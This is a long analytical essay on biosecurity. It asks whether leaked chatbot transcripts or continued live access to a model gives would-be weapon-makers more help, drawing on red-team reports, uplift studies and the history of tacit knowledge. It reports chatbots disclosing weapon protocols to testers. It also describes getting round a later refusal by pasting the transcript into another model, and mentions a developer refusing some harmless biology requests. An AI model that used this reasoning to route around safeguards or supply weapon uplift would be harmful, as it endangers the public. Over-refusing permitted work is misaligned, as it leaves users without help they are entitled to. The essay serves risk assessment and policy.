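# Leaked AI transcripts and live AI assistance: how much each helps someone build a weapon

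## What remains after a model has disclosed something and then been fixed

Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, can answer detailed technical questions in biology and chemistry. Some answers could help someone build a weapon, so developers train the models to refuse such requests and add filters to catch what the training misses. These safeguards sometimes fail. A developer that learns of a failure can change the model so that the same request no longer works, but whoever received the original answer can still keep, copy and share it. Researchers disagree about how dangerous that text remains, and therefore about how much the fix achieves.

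On 29 April 2026, The New York Times published Gabriel J.X. Dance's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons*. It described more than a dozen chatbot conversations shared by scientists from a small group of experts whom AI companies enlist to look for catastrophic risks in their products. One scientist in the American Midwest, who asked the newspaper to withhold his name, had asked Google's Deep Research, a tool that writes long reports, for a step-by-step laboratory protocol for making a virus that once caused a pandemic. The tool returned 8,000 words. The scientist judged them not entirely accurate, but thought they could still significantly help someone with malicious intent. A Google spokesperson said that the company's newest models would no longer answer the "more serious" requests, including that one.

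Dance's article leaves out the virus's name and the instructions. But anyone who sent a similar request before the model was changed may have a similar answer, and changing the model doesn't delete copies saved on other people's computers.

### Two readings of the same conversations

The chatbots' answers frightened the testers. In the summer of 2025, David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who has advised the US government on biological threats, was testing an unreleased chatbot for its developer when it laid out a plan for an attack with a modified pathogen. He told The New York Times that it was answering questions he "hadn't thought to ask". The developer later added some safeguards, but Relman considered them insufficient. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT who has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI, supplied conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude but withheld others he thought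 too dangerous to share.

The newspaper then showed the transcripts to seven outside experts in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security called some of the proposed strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought the logistical detail could help skilled biologists refine a plan, since they often find making a virus easier than turning it into a weapon. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai, doubted that an amateur could build a virus from instructions, and compared the job to taking apart a Swiss watch and putting it back together. Like Kuhn, he worried about experienced people using AI.

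Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all replied that the chats did not contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, responded to Esvelt's concern about one recipe by saying there was an enormous difference between "plausible-sounding text" and what a person would need in order to act. She also said that Anthropic had set its models to refuse biological requests aggressively, even though this meant refusing some harmless ones. Google gave the magazine Inc. a fuller statement, which appears in SarkariForms' *‘Deviousness and cunning’*. The company said that its biologists had found the information publicly available and that the answers lacked "actionable specificity".

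The testers, the outside experts and the companies' biologists all judged the transcripts by reading them, and nobody reported giving one to a person and watching what that person could then do. The companies also have an obvious interest in how the transcripts are judged. The testers' judgment may be skewed too, because a virologist who reads a flawed protocol may see at once how to repair it and so find it more usable than an untrained reader would.

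### Uplift and baseline

The dispute is about uplift, which is the increase in a person's chance of succeeding, or in their speed, compared with a baseline. The baseline is what the same person could achieve with the internet, books and other people, but without the AI output in question.

A text can be alarming and still provide no uplift. Suppose a chatbot describes how to remove an appendix in forty numbered steps, listing the instruments and every cut. Most people would find that text disturbing in the hands of an amateur. But a surgeon in training can read the same steps in a textbook, and the amateur couldn't perform the operation from either source, so the chatbot's text adds nothing to what either of them can do. People react to what a text describes, but uplift depends on what other sources are available and what the reader is able to carry out.

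In its statement to Inc., Google gave two reasons why the text provides no additional help. "Publicly available" means that readers could already learn a lot without the text. "Lacks actionable specificity" means that the text does not add to what they could already do. These are separate factual claims, so evidence against one does not refute the other.

Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) report figures that show the same gap between impressive text and uplift in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. The team, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, recruited 527 people with at most modest training in the relevant science. The participants wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, some with an ordinary search engine and some with an unreleased model. Specialists graded the plans without knowing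 which had AI help. The team counted uplift as material only if the gain was statistically significant, amounted to at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appeared both when people used the model from the start and when they used it to improve a plan they had written without it.

The specialists rated 19% of the model-assisted work in biology and 69% in chemistry as expert-level or better, with the other two fields in between. All four figures exceeded the team's 10% threshold for expert-level instruction. However, only the radiological plans showed material uplift, and the plans in biology, the field of the April transcripts, showed none. The study covered one model, and nobody carried out the plans, so the grades are specialists' forecasts. The results are still good evidence that a model can give expert-sounding instructions without making an attacker materially more capable.

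Even the better plan may not be enough to build a weapon. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, cautions in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) that more information alone may not help a person meet practical requirements such as a laboratory and dangerous materials.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists differences in how published work uses "uplift". Researchers at RAND use it for any improvement in human performance from access to AI, the UK's AI safety institute applies it to bad actors carrying out harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for differences between successive model versions. A claim of "no uplift" therefore means little unless whoever makes it specifies which people or models are being compared.

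The baseline also changes over time. Some developers compare their models with the online resources of 2023, to keep AI out of the comparison. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, points out that this is hard to do now that search engines have AI built in and the web has so many AI-written pages. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who run uplift studies. One described a "boiling frog" problem, where a large change in what people can do may never show up as uplift if the baseline rises a little each year.

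A leaked answer raises the baseline in this way. Once it is posted, anyone searching the internet can find it, and a later study might report that a model adds little over the internet when the internet already contains that model's old answer. California's SB 53, which deals with catastrophic risk from the most advanced models, writes a baseline into law. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, it excludes information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (the general-purpose kind of model behind chatbots). A library book would seem to qualify as such a source, but a circulating transcript probably would not, since a foundation model wrote it.

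### What the text gives and what the access gives

A static transcript is a saved AI answer or conversation, which people can copy and read but cannot ask follow-up questions. Live assistance is continued access to a model that answers follow-up questions about the user's own situation. A later refusal occurs when a model, after a fix, refuses to give information that it or an earlier version already disclosed. Google's change led to such a refusal. Amazon's team, by contrast, retrained its model and updated its filters before release, when no member of the public could have saved an answer.

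Companies also end live assistance by blocking the user. In July 2026, The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* summarised a Wall Street Journal report on people who had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons. Some had received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought a high school biology student could follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts, but the users presumably kept any guides they had saved. In September, Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reported that Anthropic had shut down work by scientists whose research could have helped develop such weapons, although the company could not tell whether their purpose was legitimate. This, too, prevented further answers without removing those already given.

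Fixing a model after it has disclosed a protocol comes too late if the text gives most of the help, because anyone who has a good protocol already has the part that mattered. The fix still protects if most of the help comes from continued access to the model, because people fail while carrying out the protocol and the model no longer answers them at that stage.

Some arithmetic makes the disagreement exact. Let *b* be a person's chance of success at the baseline, *t* the chance with the saved text added, and *a* the chance with the text and live assistance together. The whole uplift then splits into two parts:

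*a* − *b* = (*t* − *b*) + (*a* − *t*)

The part *t* − *b* comes from the text, and a later refusal cannot remove it. A later refusal can remove at most *a* − *t*, and it removes all of that only if the person cannot get the same help elsewhere, for instance from an older version that still answers. In an invented example, *b* is 1% and *a* is 11%. If *t* is 10%, the text accounts for nine of the ten points and a later refusal can remove only one. If *t* is 2%, a later refusal can remove nine. If *a* is barely above *b*, the total increase is tiny, which is roughly what the companies said of the April conversations. A later refusal would then add little safety, but the text would also do little harm.

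Both claims have serious support, some of it from the same organisation. Jasper Götting works at SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risk. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* he said there is a "stark qualitative difference" between getting all the information put together in one answer and having to hunt for the pieces and probably failing. He was speaking of people who use a chatbot, but the point also applies to a saved copy of the answer, because its readers don't have to hunt for the pieces either. His colleague Seth Donoughe described a different worry in TIME's *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*. He said almost anyone can now consult a non-judgmental virology expert that might walk them through complex laboratory work, which a saved file cannot do. The two views are compatible, since saved answers and live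 help can both add to the risk, but how much each adds is an open question.

The sizes also depend on the reader. A trained biologist may have enough tacit knowledge (the know-how that written instructions usually leave out) to turn a faulty protocol into a working one, so *t* could lie close to *a*. It could lie close to *b* for a novice, who may not have enough of that knowledge.

### Evidence that could decide between them

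The direct test is an experiment in which three groups do the same harmless laboratory task. The first group has the internet and books, the second also has a saved AI transcript, and the third has all of that plus a live model. If the transcript group does nearly as well as the live-model group, and clearly better than the internet group, then the text gives most of the help. If the transcript group does no better than the internet group, but the live-model group does better than both, then the help comes from access to the live model. The task has to be physical. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson et al., 2025) separates "real uplift" in a working laboratory from the knowledge-based kind that written exercises capture, and Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* concludes that answering the sceptics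 would probably take physical studies.

The usual study design cannot make this split. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, 15 were randomised trials that compared people with and without access to a model. Those with access get the model's text and its follow-up answers together, so the trials measure only the combined effect. The Amazon experiment came somewhat closer, because some participants wrote a plan on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. Gupta and colleagues found that in at least one field the model's effects on new and existing plans went in opposite directions. Evidently, how much a model helps depends on whether the person already has a document. But the document in that study was the participant's own plan, and no group worked from a saved AI answer.

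*AI-Mediated Negotiation* (2026) makes the missing comparison between live AI help and a static document, though for negotiation coaching. In its experiment, 267 people prepared with a purpose-built AI coach, an ordinary chatbot or a static handbook based on the same theory as the coach. The coach reduced fear more than the ordinary chatbot did, but the handbook scored higher than both on ease of use and on how empowered people felt. In interviews, participants said they had wanted an overview before specific advice, and the coach's turn-by-turn format gave them the specific advice first. The result shows that a conversation does not always serve people better than a document. It is weak evidence about weapons, because feeling empowered is very different from completing a laboratory procedure.

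Less direct evidence can also inform the estimate of *t*. Frequent errors in AI-written protocols would suggest a lower value, especially if readers cannot spot them without help, and past cases in which people succeeded from a manual alone would suggest a higher one. Any trial would also have to choose whose transcript to hand out. The April conversations were led by scientists who knew what to ask, so the transcripts contain some of their skill, whereas a novice with live access has to come up with the questions. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected little uplift for a complete beginner who had never used such tools. Such a beginner might get more from an expert's saved conversation than from their own live one.

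## What live assistance can do that a saved text cannot

The gain from live assistance over a saved text, *a* − *t*, can come from five kinds of help. A model can fit its advice to the user's equipment and skill, work out why an attempt failed, correct its own earlier mistakes, raise matters the user did not know to ask about, and keep a long project organized. A good document, though written in advance, can do some of these well but others hardly at all.

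### Fitting advice to equipment and skill

Someone writing a protocol has to guess who will read it and what equipment they will have. A careful author can cover the common machines, suggest substitutes and explain the basics for beginners, but can't allow for a machine they have never heard of. Each addition also makes the document longer for readers who don't need it.

A live model can identify what a particular reader is missing. This matters because the same text can help some readers much more than others. In *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026), a study of how people help robots recover from failures, language models wrote 24 requests for help, and people tried to carry them out. Those with reference information succeeded in 74% of trials, compared with 58% for those without it, although both groups read the same requests. The tasks were not laboratory work, but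 a protocol that omits something its author took for granted would probably also work better for readers who already know it.

Live assistance can also give instructions that badly mismatch the user's equipment. While preparing the experiment in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, the team at Los Alamos National Laboratory let volunteers use a version of ChatGPT with voice and video. It often told them to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. The problem seemed to go away when the team switched to a reasoning model, but participants then found its answers so long that reading them slowed the work. A saved protocol could contain the same mistake, but a user with live assistance can reply that the button doesn't exist.

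### Diagnosing a failure

Many manuals have a section on what usually goes wrong. For common failures, Klempner (2026) therefore overstates the difference in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability* by arguing that a manual cannot tell its reader why an attempt failed, whereas a leading AI model may be able to. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, more usefully separate known problems from unfamiliar ones. Drawing on laboratory experience rather than measurements, they and their colleagues at SecureBio estimate that a beginner needs weeks to months to learn to spot known problems, for which written fixes exist. They estimate that learning to adjust a protocol to local equipment and conditions takes months to years, and that learning to diagnose failures no document covers takes years. If these estimates are roughly right, a document can help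 a good deal with familiar failures, and live assistance matters most for unfamiliar ones.

Models are less dependable on those. *Operon-S1* (2026) describes an AI agent's results, in several configurations, on 62 laboratory problems. Each problem consisted of a protocol and a report of what had gone wrong, and the agent had to name the faulty step and how to fix it. It got 780 of 1,060 answers right (74%), but 14 of the problems accounted for 191 of the 280 wrong answers. The agent attempted each problem about 17 times, so it must have been wrong roughly four times in five on those 14 and about one time in nine on the rest. A user stuck on one of the 14 would have gained little by asking again.

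The models tested in *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) did comparatively well at drawing conclusions from experimental evidence. They did worse when the answer depended on an expert's sense of the most likely or best approach, which the paper suggests may explain their weaker results in troubleshooting and adapting protocols.

A novice could show a live assistant a photograph of a problem they don't have the words to describe, whereas a document can only offer pictures of other people's failures. So far, models read such photographs unreliably. In *LabOPBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell short of full marks on 83, 89 and 94 of 100 chemistry questions that came with visual evidence. The marking was strict, since two experts could identify a definite error in only 159 of those 266 answers. All three models have also since had successors. In *Chat Debugging* (2026), a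 study of students using chatbots to find faults in electronic circuits, almost all the factual errors came after a model had analysed an image.

Not everyone with access to live assistance sends it images. The research group Active Site gave 77 novices eight weeks of laboratory time with leading models from mid-2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that they sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded an image. Neither heavier use nor more images predicted success at growing cells. The advice may still have helped, because people who were struggling may have asked more.

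Database queries are an easier case, since a user can test a fix within seconds. In *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?* (2026), participants completed 32 of 43 tasks with a model and a search engine, and 5 of 16 with search alone, but 9 of those 32 model-assisted solutions were wrong. Live diagnosis can help a person get past a problem and still leave an error they haven't noticed.

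### Correcting mistakes and raising unasked questions

Unlike a saved transcript, a live model can correct its mistakes, but usually only if the user suspects one or reports a result that doesn't fit. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the conversations and notebooks from the Active Site trial. Of the 60 people with models who got as far as requesting materials for one of the tasks, 27 were still using a wrong combination in their last attempt, despite having had weeks to ask about it. The models had often given incorrect advice, and asking the same model again is a poor way to check its answer.

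Someone with live access can get better advice from newer models, while a saved transcript keeps its original errors. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the consequential mistakes that the 2025 models had made. A document's author can remove much of a saved text's disadvantage by testing and correcting the protocol before passing it on, but a raw transcript can circulate without anybody having tried it.

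Readers may be more likely to learn what they did not know to ask about from a document than from a live model. An author can put a warning beside the step it concerns, where the reader will see it without asking. *Touching or Chatting* (2026), a study of blind and low-vision people learning about chart types, concluded that learning with a chatbot depends largely on the learner's own questions, and that novices may struggle to see the gaps in their knowledge. One participant wanted the chatbot to check that he understood each idea before moving on. Hong and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for their results. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that models working alone often outscored novices using them, so the models must have had knowledge that the novices failed to draw out.

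Models sometimes produce information the user didn't ask for, as one did for David Relman, though an expert's questions may have prompted this. Any such information is also in the saved text for every later reader.

### Keeping a long project in order

A written plan can set out the order of work, the time each stage needs and which stages depend on others. This is useful for work like the Active Site trial, which ran for 39 sessions and had participants working on several tasks at once, some of which could start only after another had succeeded. But a plan written in advance can't include the fact that Tuesday's batch failed and Thursday's work has to move. Alexe (2026) points out in *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* that chatbots can keep context across sessions, which would let a user ask what to do next without explaining everything again. An up-to-date notebook and calendar do much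 of the same job, though, so someone with only a saved text would probably miss this function least.

### How repairs add up over twenty steps

Errors compound over a long task, so a small change in how often a person recovers from failures can greatly change the final result. Suppose someone restores an old clock by following 20 written steps. If each step goes right 90% of the time and any failure ruins the clock, the restoration succeeds 12% of the time (0.9²⁰).

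Now suppose a live model lets the person repair 70% of failed steps. Each step then comes out right 97% of the time (the original 90%, plus 70% of the remaining 10%), and the whole job succeeds 54% of the time. If bad advice halves the repair rate to 35%, each step comes out right 93.5% of the time and the whole job 26%. In general, with *n* steps, a chance *p* of getting each one right and a repair rate *r*, the chance of success is

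(*p* + (1 − *p*)*r*)ⁿ

This assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that failing at one doesn't change the chance of failing at another. Real failures often have a common cause, such as a clumsy worker or a misread instruction. If the average success rate is still 90% per step but the failures are concentrated in a few people, more people finish the clock. In the extreme case, nine people in ten never make a mistake and the tenth always does, so 90% succeed from the text alone and live assistance can add much less.

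Suppose instead that 19 of the steps go right 99% of the time and the remaining one only 15% of the time. Someone with the text alone still has a 12% chance of completing every step, but the value of live assistance now depends almost entirely on how much it helps with the hard step.

| Failed steps that live assistance repairs | Twenty equal steps | One hard step, nineteen easy ones |
|---|---|---|
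| None | 12% | 12% |
| 35% | 26% | 40% |
| 70% | 54% | 70% |
| 70% on easy steps, none on the hard one | n/a | 14% |

The Active Site trial looks more like the right-hand column. Among the people who had models, 69% completed the cell-culture task, 16% completed the task that Rodriguez and colleagues re-examined, and only 5% completed all three core tasks. The results in *Operon-S1* suggest that an average repair rate can mislead. If a model repairs 89% of failures on the easy steps but only 20% on the hard one, roughly as the agent did, the clock gets finished 31% of the time rather than 70%.

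Someone with only the text can also start again. In the version with equal steps, six complete attempts give a 54% chance that at least one succeeds, which matches a single attempt with good live assistance. This takes up to six times the work and materials. By Klempner's rule of thumb, roughly half of would-be attackers give up each time the required effort doubles, so only about one in six would do six times as much. Starting again also helps only if the failures are accidents. If the text contains an error, a reader who follows it will repeat it every time.

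### What the text has that live access lacks

Anyone can copy a saved text without limit, and the developer cannot withdraw it. The same can be true of software. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a customer who used Claude to help build a phone-surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the account, but the ban did not affect the finished system, which ran on the customer's side with a different model.

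Live use of a developer's own service also leaves a record, whereas people can read a saved text without the developer seeing them. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, for violations of every kind. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) gives OpenAI's count of its reports to the police, which the company did not break down by type of threat. Records also allow answers to be checked afterwards. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) says that scientists and defence experts apparently reviewed the answers those users received to judge how accurate and helpful they were.

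A live model can also become more restrictive as a conversation goes on. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI plans to have ChatGPT share less when a user's recent chats contain warning signs of violence. A saved file is the same for every reader. Klempner adds that knowing they are being watched can deter attackers. All of this applies only when the developer runs the model. Alexe notes that outsiders can't easily observe conversations with a model on the user's own computer, so using one is nearly as private as reading.

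### Cases in between

A single saved answer is clearly different from live access, but the difference is less clear for a long conversation that already contains troubleshooting, because the reader gets a record of someone else's failures and how the model dealt with them. How much that helps depends on whether the reader runs into the same failures. If the conversation covers half of the failures a new reader will have, and its advice works for 70% of those, the reader can fix 35% of failed steps. In the clock example with equal steps, that raises the chance of success from 12% to 26% without a live model.

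It also matters whether the troubleshooting in a transcript came from real attempts. Klempner describes a 54-page session in which a model gave detailed help with every stage of a biological attack. The testers played a lone attacker in conversation, so the session could not record what goes wrong when someone actually tries. A participant in the Active Site trial who sent 23 prompts in each of the 39 sessions would have produced a record of about 900 prompts, many of them about real failures. That record would be a much better troubleshooting guide, though it might also contain the mistake that kept the participant from succeeding.

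A collection of many transcripts covers more failures than a single one, but each added transcript tends to contribute fewer new ones, because common failures will appear early and rare ones may never appear. The transcripts will also contradict one another. In the task that Rodriguez and colleagues studied, 12 of the 60 participants who requested materials eventually succeeded. A reader with all 60 sets of conversations could learn a lot by comparing them if they knew who had succeeded, but otherwise would have no obvious way to tell good advice from bad.

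Someone could also condense the collection into a guide. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) tested this in tutoring. A model wrote guidance based on conversations that contained both expert and novice replies to students, and novices then trained with it. The gap between their replies and the experts' was smaller than it was for novices who trained with a framework that researchers had built from interviews with expert tutors. The advantage almost disappeared when the model had to fit its guidance into three steps, as that framework did. Tutoring is a matter of choosing words, so written guidance suits it better than it suits laboratory work. Still, the result shows that a fixed document can teach some of what experts do but don't explain.

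A forum where readers compare results is a form of live assistance from people instead of a model. Members can diagnose each other's failures and correct the original text, so the document improves as it circulates. They may be slow or wrong, and a stranger who asks for help there risks being noticed by moderators and the police. But members can keep helping even if an AI developer later refuses to. The Active Site trial did not measure how much such exchanges help, because Hong and colleagues let participants read forums but not post on them.

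Pasting the transcript into another model is the closest substitute for the help the first model refused to give. The second model only has to work out what went wrong with the protocol, which the agent in *Operon-S1* did correctly 74% of the time. Even fairly old open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had some of this ability. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that its two open-weight models beat the average human score of 40% on virology troubleshooting questions, although they did worse than scientists with PhDs at repairing flawed protocols. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), another open model roughly matched human experts on virology troubleshooting. If a second model is willing to answer, the user loses only the difference in quality between its help and the first model's.

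## Tacit knowledge and whether a model can supply it

Many biosecurity researchers think beginners fail mainly because they lack tacit knowledge. They doubt that a would-be attacker needs more text, which is what pasting a transcript into a second model produces. If they are right, the value of a later refusal depends on how much tacit knowledge a model can pass on in conversation and how much a saved transcript can also pass on.

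### What people know but don't write down

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, introduced the idea of tacit knowledge in the 1950s and later summed it up by saying that we can know more than we can tell. Most cyclists, for example, can't explain how they keep their balance. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), Polanyi argued that scientists rely on traditions and learned practices as well as explicit methods.

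Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, later divided tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could write down but haven't, perhaps to keep it secret or because they didn't realise a reader would need it. Somatic tacit knowledge lies in the body, like the cyclist's balance. Collective tacit knowledge lies in a community's practice. According to Taber's review of Collins's 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins locates this kind in society rather than in any one person and thinks machines can't do things that depend on interpreting a social context.

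A bread recipe can lack all three kinds of tacit knowledge. Its author may forget to mention that their oven runs hot, which is relational knowledge. The feel of properly kneaded dough is somatic, and a sense of what the neighbourhood counts as a good loaf is collective. A phone call to the author could reveal that the oven runs hot, but it would help much less with the feel of the dough.

### The laser that nobody built from the literature

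The classic evidence comes from physics. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced how laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. Anyone who had built the simpler version could make another in a few days. In 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed scientists there and later at five North American laboratories. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, although several had tried and some had access to unpublished reports. The laboratories that succeeded had visited and telephoned people with a working laser, or had sent someone to work with them.

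Collins later gave an example of what the documents left out, in Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*. A physicist working from a circuit diagram would naturally put a heavy component on the bench, but the laser would then fail because the wire connecting them was too long. Someone who had visited another laboratory would know to build a frame that held the component close to the laser. This advice could be given in one sentence, but someone with only the diagram had no reason to ask for it.

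Scientists sometimes passed on misleading information. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of a metal part and gave the impression that it had to be machined very precisely. A British group found this impossible and lost perhaps six months and £2,000. Another British group had built a working laser with the part filed roughly to shape, and an American group had built one using lengths of aluminium banister rail.

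Conversation clearly helped. Staff at an American laboratory set out to follow an unusually detailed article, with scale drawings and part numbers. They began by phoning the authors, and changed the material of one part as a result. But in the cases Collins describes, calls supplemented visits rather than replacing them. Everyone who successfully taught others had built a working laser. Scientists twice told him of failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built one.

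A language model has never built anything either, which counts against it as a teacher. But it has learned from written accounts by many people who have, including accounts of what went wrong, whereas Collins's unsuccessful go-betweens may have known little beyond the design. The agent in *Operon-S1* could diagnose most faulty protocols despite having no laboratory experience.

Collins qualified his result. He had chosen a new field, where few people could have learned the relevant skills during their training, and he allowed that a laboratory might some day succeed from publications alone. Some of the gaps in the publications were deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory told him that what you publish is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Rival scientists would answer a visitor's questions but volunteer nothing.

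A second case shows more precisely what personal contact adds. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, followed physicists at Glasgow University who were trying to repeat a 20-year-old Russian measurement of how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating. They succeeded in 1999, after a week in Moscow and two week-long visits from a Moscow scientist. They had learned to hang the crystal on a much shorter thread, to spend half as long pumping air out before trial runs, and to keep making tiny adjustments for days after getting a result they would previously have accepted. Each lesson can be written in a sentence, and a Russian book even had a diagram with the short thread, but readers could easily take it for a schematic drawing.

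Too much or too little grease on the thread spoiled the measurement, and the physicists could not put the right amount into words. One of them said he judged it by looking at the band of grease and had "a feel for what's enough".

The Glasgow team solved another problem by email. The Moscow scientist had left a crystal behind, and the team spent three weeks trying 20 ways of hanging it without getting a good result. When they wrote to him, he checked his laboratory's notebooks and found that the crystal was not as good as he had told them, so neither more skill nor a better manual would have helped.

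### Copying weapons from designs

A chapter by MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi in *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996) examines whether states can copy a nuclear weapon from its design. Physicists at the start of the American project thought designing the bomb would be the easy part. The first plans for the Los Alamos laboratory provided for a few dozen scientists and assistants, but within three years it had about 3,000 technical staff, many of them working on practical engineering problems that nobody had foreseen.

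Later programmes started with much better information and still took longer. The Soviet Union had a detailed description and diagram from the spy Klaus Fuchs, and took four years to copy the bomb. Britain had more than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, and they helped write a manual from memory. The British bomb took five years, and its final design differed from the original. Pakistan was working from a proven Chinese design, but an American official reportedly said that having a design didn't mean it could build a working bomb on the first try.

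These delays are only a rough measure of missing know-how. Both countries also had to produce the nuclear material, and the British project struggled to get skilled staff released from other government work. MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and former laboratory staff, who stressed the need for human judgment. But they note that some may have wanted to defend nuclear testing, which is how designers develop that judgment, and they don't regard the evidence as conclusive. In their newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they also accept that people willing to take short cuts might put together a crude device reasonably quickly.

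Designing a weapon is a smaller task than building one. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes a secret American experiment in which three young physicists, chosen for their ignorance of nuclear weapons, had to produce a credible design from unclassified sources. Their work is good evidence of how much a capable reader can design from public documents, but it provides little evidence about the engineering that occupied most of Los Alamos.

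Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University is the main historian of this problem in biology. *Barriers to bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) argues that intangible factors, such as how an organisation manages its people and spreads knowledge among them, held back both state programmes and terrorist groups. Secrecy made this worse by stopping people from learning from one another. *Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2015) concludes that bioweapons programmes rarely achieved what their sponsors expected, however much they spent.

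Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's most telling case, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* (*Georgetown Journal of International Affairs*), is that of two Soviet biological weapons that one institute designed and other plants had to produce. The plants received extensive protocols and samples, but their staff could not make either weapon until the designers came to help. At one plant, in Kazakhstan, production took five years. The designers filled the gaps in the staff's knowledge, but adapting the protocol to the site's equipment, workforce and environment took three additional years of experiments, and the resulting weapon differed from the original.

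The Kazakh plant's staff had better documents than any chatbot user is likely to get, and they still needed help. The case is weaker evidence about a lone attacker, who lacks a state's resources but might attempt something far smaller than industrial production.

### An argument with a gap in it

This history suggests a reason to think that later refusals protect people even after a transcript has leaked:

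1. Making a weapon requires tacit knowledge.
2. A saved transcript does not contain it.
3. Live assistance supplies it.
4. So the transcript gives an attacker little, and continued access gives a lot.

In the notation used earlier, the conclusion is that *t* lies close to *b*, while *a* is well above both.

A tension between steps 2 and 3 weakens the argument. If tacit knowledge means what nobody can put into words, neither a transcript nor a chatbot can convey it, since both rely mostly on words. If it also includes things that people could say but usually don't, a chatbot can supply some of it, but a transcript may contain some too. The argument works best for know-how that people can put into words only once somebody asks the right question.

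Researchers often use the term "tacit knowledge" loosely enough to hide this problem. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), a set of multiple-choice questions that measure models' hazardous knowledge, counts the knowledge needed to troubleshoot experiments as a type of tacit knowledge. But anything that fits into a multiple-choice question is already in words, so a model can write it in an answer that someone can save.

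Step 1 is also disputed. Jia and colleagues at SecureBio argue that the simplest route to causing harm with biology needs only basic laboratory skills. They estimate that beginners can learn manual techniques in days with supervision and in weeks without it. As evidence that ordinary people can acquire these skills, they cite the roughly 131,500 biology and biomedical degrees awarded in the United States in 2022 and the 7,500 students, some still in high school, who enter the iGEM bioengineering competition each year. Most of these people had teachers, so the figures are better evidence of how many people can learn than of how many could learn alone. Jia and colleagues also mention teenagers who have grown gene-edited bacteria at home.

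Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge*, written for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, takes nearly the opposite view. She compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by watching someone else and then failing under supervision. She writes that students can need more than 50 attempts even to move small amounts of liquid accurately. But 50 attempts need not take more than a few days, which fits SecureBio's estimate well. Her better argument is that many steps each demand dozens of small judgments, and that someone in an improvised laboratory might take weeks to work out why everything keeps failing. A reader who had worked with DNA replied that she was exaggerating slightly, because basic coordination is enough for most of this work.

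### What a live model can put into words

Step 3 matters most, because without it a later refusal takes away nothing valuable. Collins's sapphire paper gives a finer classification than the three kinds above, listing five things a visitor can learn in another scientist's laboratory. These differ in how likely each is to reach someone through a saved text or a chatbot. The last two columns of the table apply his categories to AI, which Collins did not do.

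| What the visitor learns | Why the instructions omit it | From a saved text | From a live model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealed knowledge | The author kept it back or had no space | Only if the original user drew it out | Often, if other sources describe it |
| Mismatched salience | Neither side realises that it matters | Rarely | Yes, if the user describes enough of the set-up |
| Ostensive knowledge | It takes pointing, showing or feeling | Hardly at all | A little, if the user can show the work and the model reads the image correctly |
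| Unrecognised knowledge | The expert does it without noticing | No | Only if somebody has since noticed and explained it |
| Uncognised knowledge | Nobody knows how they do it | No | No |

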